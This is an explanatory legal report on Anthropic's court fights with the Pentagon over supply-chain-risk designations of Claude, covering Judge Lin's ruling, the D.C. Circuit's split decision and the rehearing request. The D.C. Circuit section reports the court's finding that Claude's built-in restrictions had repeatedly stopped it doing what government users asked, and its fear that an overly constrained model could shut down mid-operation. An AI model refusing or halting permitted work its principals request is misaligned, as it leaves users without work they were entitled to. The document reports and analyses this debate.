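- It had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It had denied Anthropic the chance to respond before being harmed, which the Fifth Amendment required.
- Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252, and Hegseth had not followed the law's procedures, as the government conceded.
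- The designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to make a basic case that the government had punished it for protected speech. The government then had to rebut that case, and Lin found that it had not. She also considered the *Pickering* test, which courts use when the government acts as an employer or customer. The test weighs a person's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin thought the test did not apply and that Anthropic would have won even if it did.

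Lin drew some of her evidence from the Pentagon's conduct at the time, which she found inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its software. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Immediately after the government acted against the company, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with it and wrote that "we are very close here".

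Lin ruled partly against Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the government's actions violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken either no relevant action against the company or only temporary steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it wanted.

CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* that the ruling permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures. Judge Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order against doing any business with Anthropic, and the Section 3252 designation, according to Defense News. The ruling changed little immediately for Air Force contractors because her March injunction had already blocked that designation.

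Michael dismissed the ruling two weeks later, accusing Anthropic of choosing a friendly court and calling the D.C. Circuit case "the more important one". That case did matter more in practice, because the Pentagon still had a formal basis for keeping Claude out of its contracts as long as the FASCSA designation survived.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which included Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Fifteen sets of outside supporters had filed briefs for Anthropic, among them employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Only Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed one for the government.

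In the opinion, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating its own or its contractors' use of Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, he wrote, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

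Defense News reported that Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. This danger differs from the one in the government's memorandum because it would not require Anthropic to have secret access to Claude after delivery. Training the model beforehand to refuse something a commander later wanted would be enough.

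The main legal question was whether that danger counts as a "supply chain risk" under FASCSA. The law covers the risk that someone might sabotage a product, "maliciously" add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product. The person must do so to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so it covered only people with harmful intentions. The majority disagreed, saying the test was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took the law's two central words, "manipulate" and "deny", to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "to decline to grant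 or allow". Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model's design to deny a function, whatever its motive.

Suppose a company sells the Air Force a mapping program but disables it over certain countries because its license does not cover them. Under the majority's definitions, the company could be a supply chain risk because it designed the program to withhold a function, even though it told the Air Force about the limit before the sale. Anthropic's reading would exclude the company because it had no hostile purpose and hid nothing.

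Henderson's reading of the law was close to Anthropic's. Using the same rules for interpreting statutes, along with the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable "immediately poses not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

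The statute's text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. For a commander, a program that fails in battle is equally dangerous whether its maker was hostile or merely cautious. But "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Henderson's objection is also serious, because almost all software has limits that its maker chose. Under the majority's reading, an ordinary supplier's main protection is the requirement that an agency head find exclusion necessary and less intrusive measures unavailable. The majority said that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when such findings involve national security.

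The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. The February 24 ultimatum supports that view, because Hegseth made the designation depend on Anthropic's answer about "all lawful uses". The refusal explains less well why he attacked the company's "arrogance" and tried to cut it off from customers with no connection to the military.

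FASCSA lets an agency head delay the usual notice when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The Pentagon could reply that an abrupt shutdown in wartime would also have been dangerous.

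### Why both decisions could stand

The two courts reviewed different designations, and neither could overturn the other's decision. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, which cannot hear challenges under FASCSA.

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes |
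| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it needed a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation blocked permanently | Designation upheld |

The different answers on the definition need not conflict. Section 3252 is limited to adversaries and FASCSA is not, so a company could be a risk under FASCSA alone.

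The disagreement over the Constitution is harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same dispute. Lin relied on officials' public statements about Anthropic, while Katsas relied on the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Both things happened, but the judges disagreed about which one caused the designation.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from military contracts because one valid designation was enough to do so. Under Lin's decision, contractors could still use Claude for civilian customers, and Trump's order to every federal agency remained blocked.

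### Whether the Air Force renewed its demand

The Air Force had told contractors that its guidance might change with the litigation. After September 25, it had a favorable ruling and four days left before the Pentagon's deadline. It could have reissued the July instruction with a stronger argument.

No renewed demand has become public. Defense News did not mention one in its report on the ruling, and neither did Vincent in an article about the case almost four weeks later. This is weak evidence that the Air Force did not renew its demand, because the July letter became public only about a month after contractors received it, and another letter could have gone unreported.

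The Air Force also had reasons not to send a new instruction. The ruling upheld the Pentagon's power to keep Anthropic out of contracts and subcontracts, but it did not give a letter the force of a contract change. In most cases, the Air Force would still have needed contracting officers to make removal binding. Anthropic said on the day of the ruling that it might ask the full court to review the decision, so the Air Force might have had to reverse course again if it had sent an instruction in October.

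According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, rather than rely on the suspension. The advice was cautious, since the government had accepted that purely commercial use was allowed. But a company that found it expensive to keep its military and civilian work separate might reasonably have decided that Claude was no longer worth the trouble.

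### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or "en banc", meaning before the full court. Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, and usually do so only when it is exceptionally important or the panel's decision conflicts with earlier ones. Anthropic argued that both were true.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's main objection, that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. More broadly, it warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the decision stood, according to Law360's *Anthropic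 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that they argued the security rationale was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. They also complained that the Pentagon had not explained why it should be able to carry out mass domestic surveillance, and had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to use military AI within international law.

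No other appeals court can revisit the panel's decision, which makes it the governing law on FASCSA designations across the country. The former officials wrote that "no other court can revisit" it, but the Supreme Court could still take the case. Their point about timing is stronger against Hegseth's February post than against the FASCSA designation, which followed a written determination in March.

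Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but a split panel and a conflicting decision from California make this case a better candidate for rehearing than most.

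The request was still pending when Morse wrote. Even if the court grants the request, the designation is unlikely to disappear at once, because the court refused in April to suspend it while the case continued.
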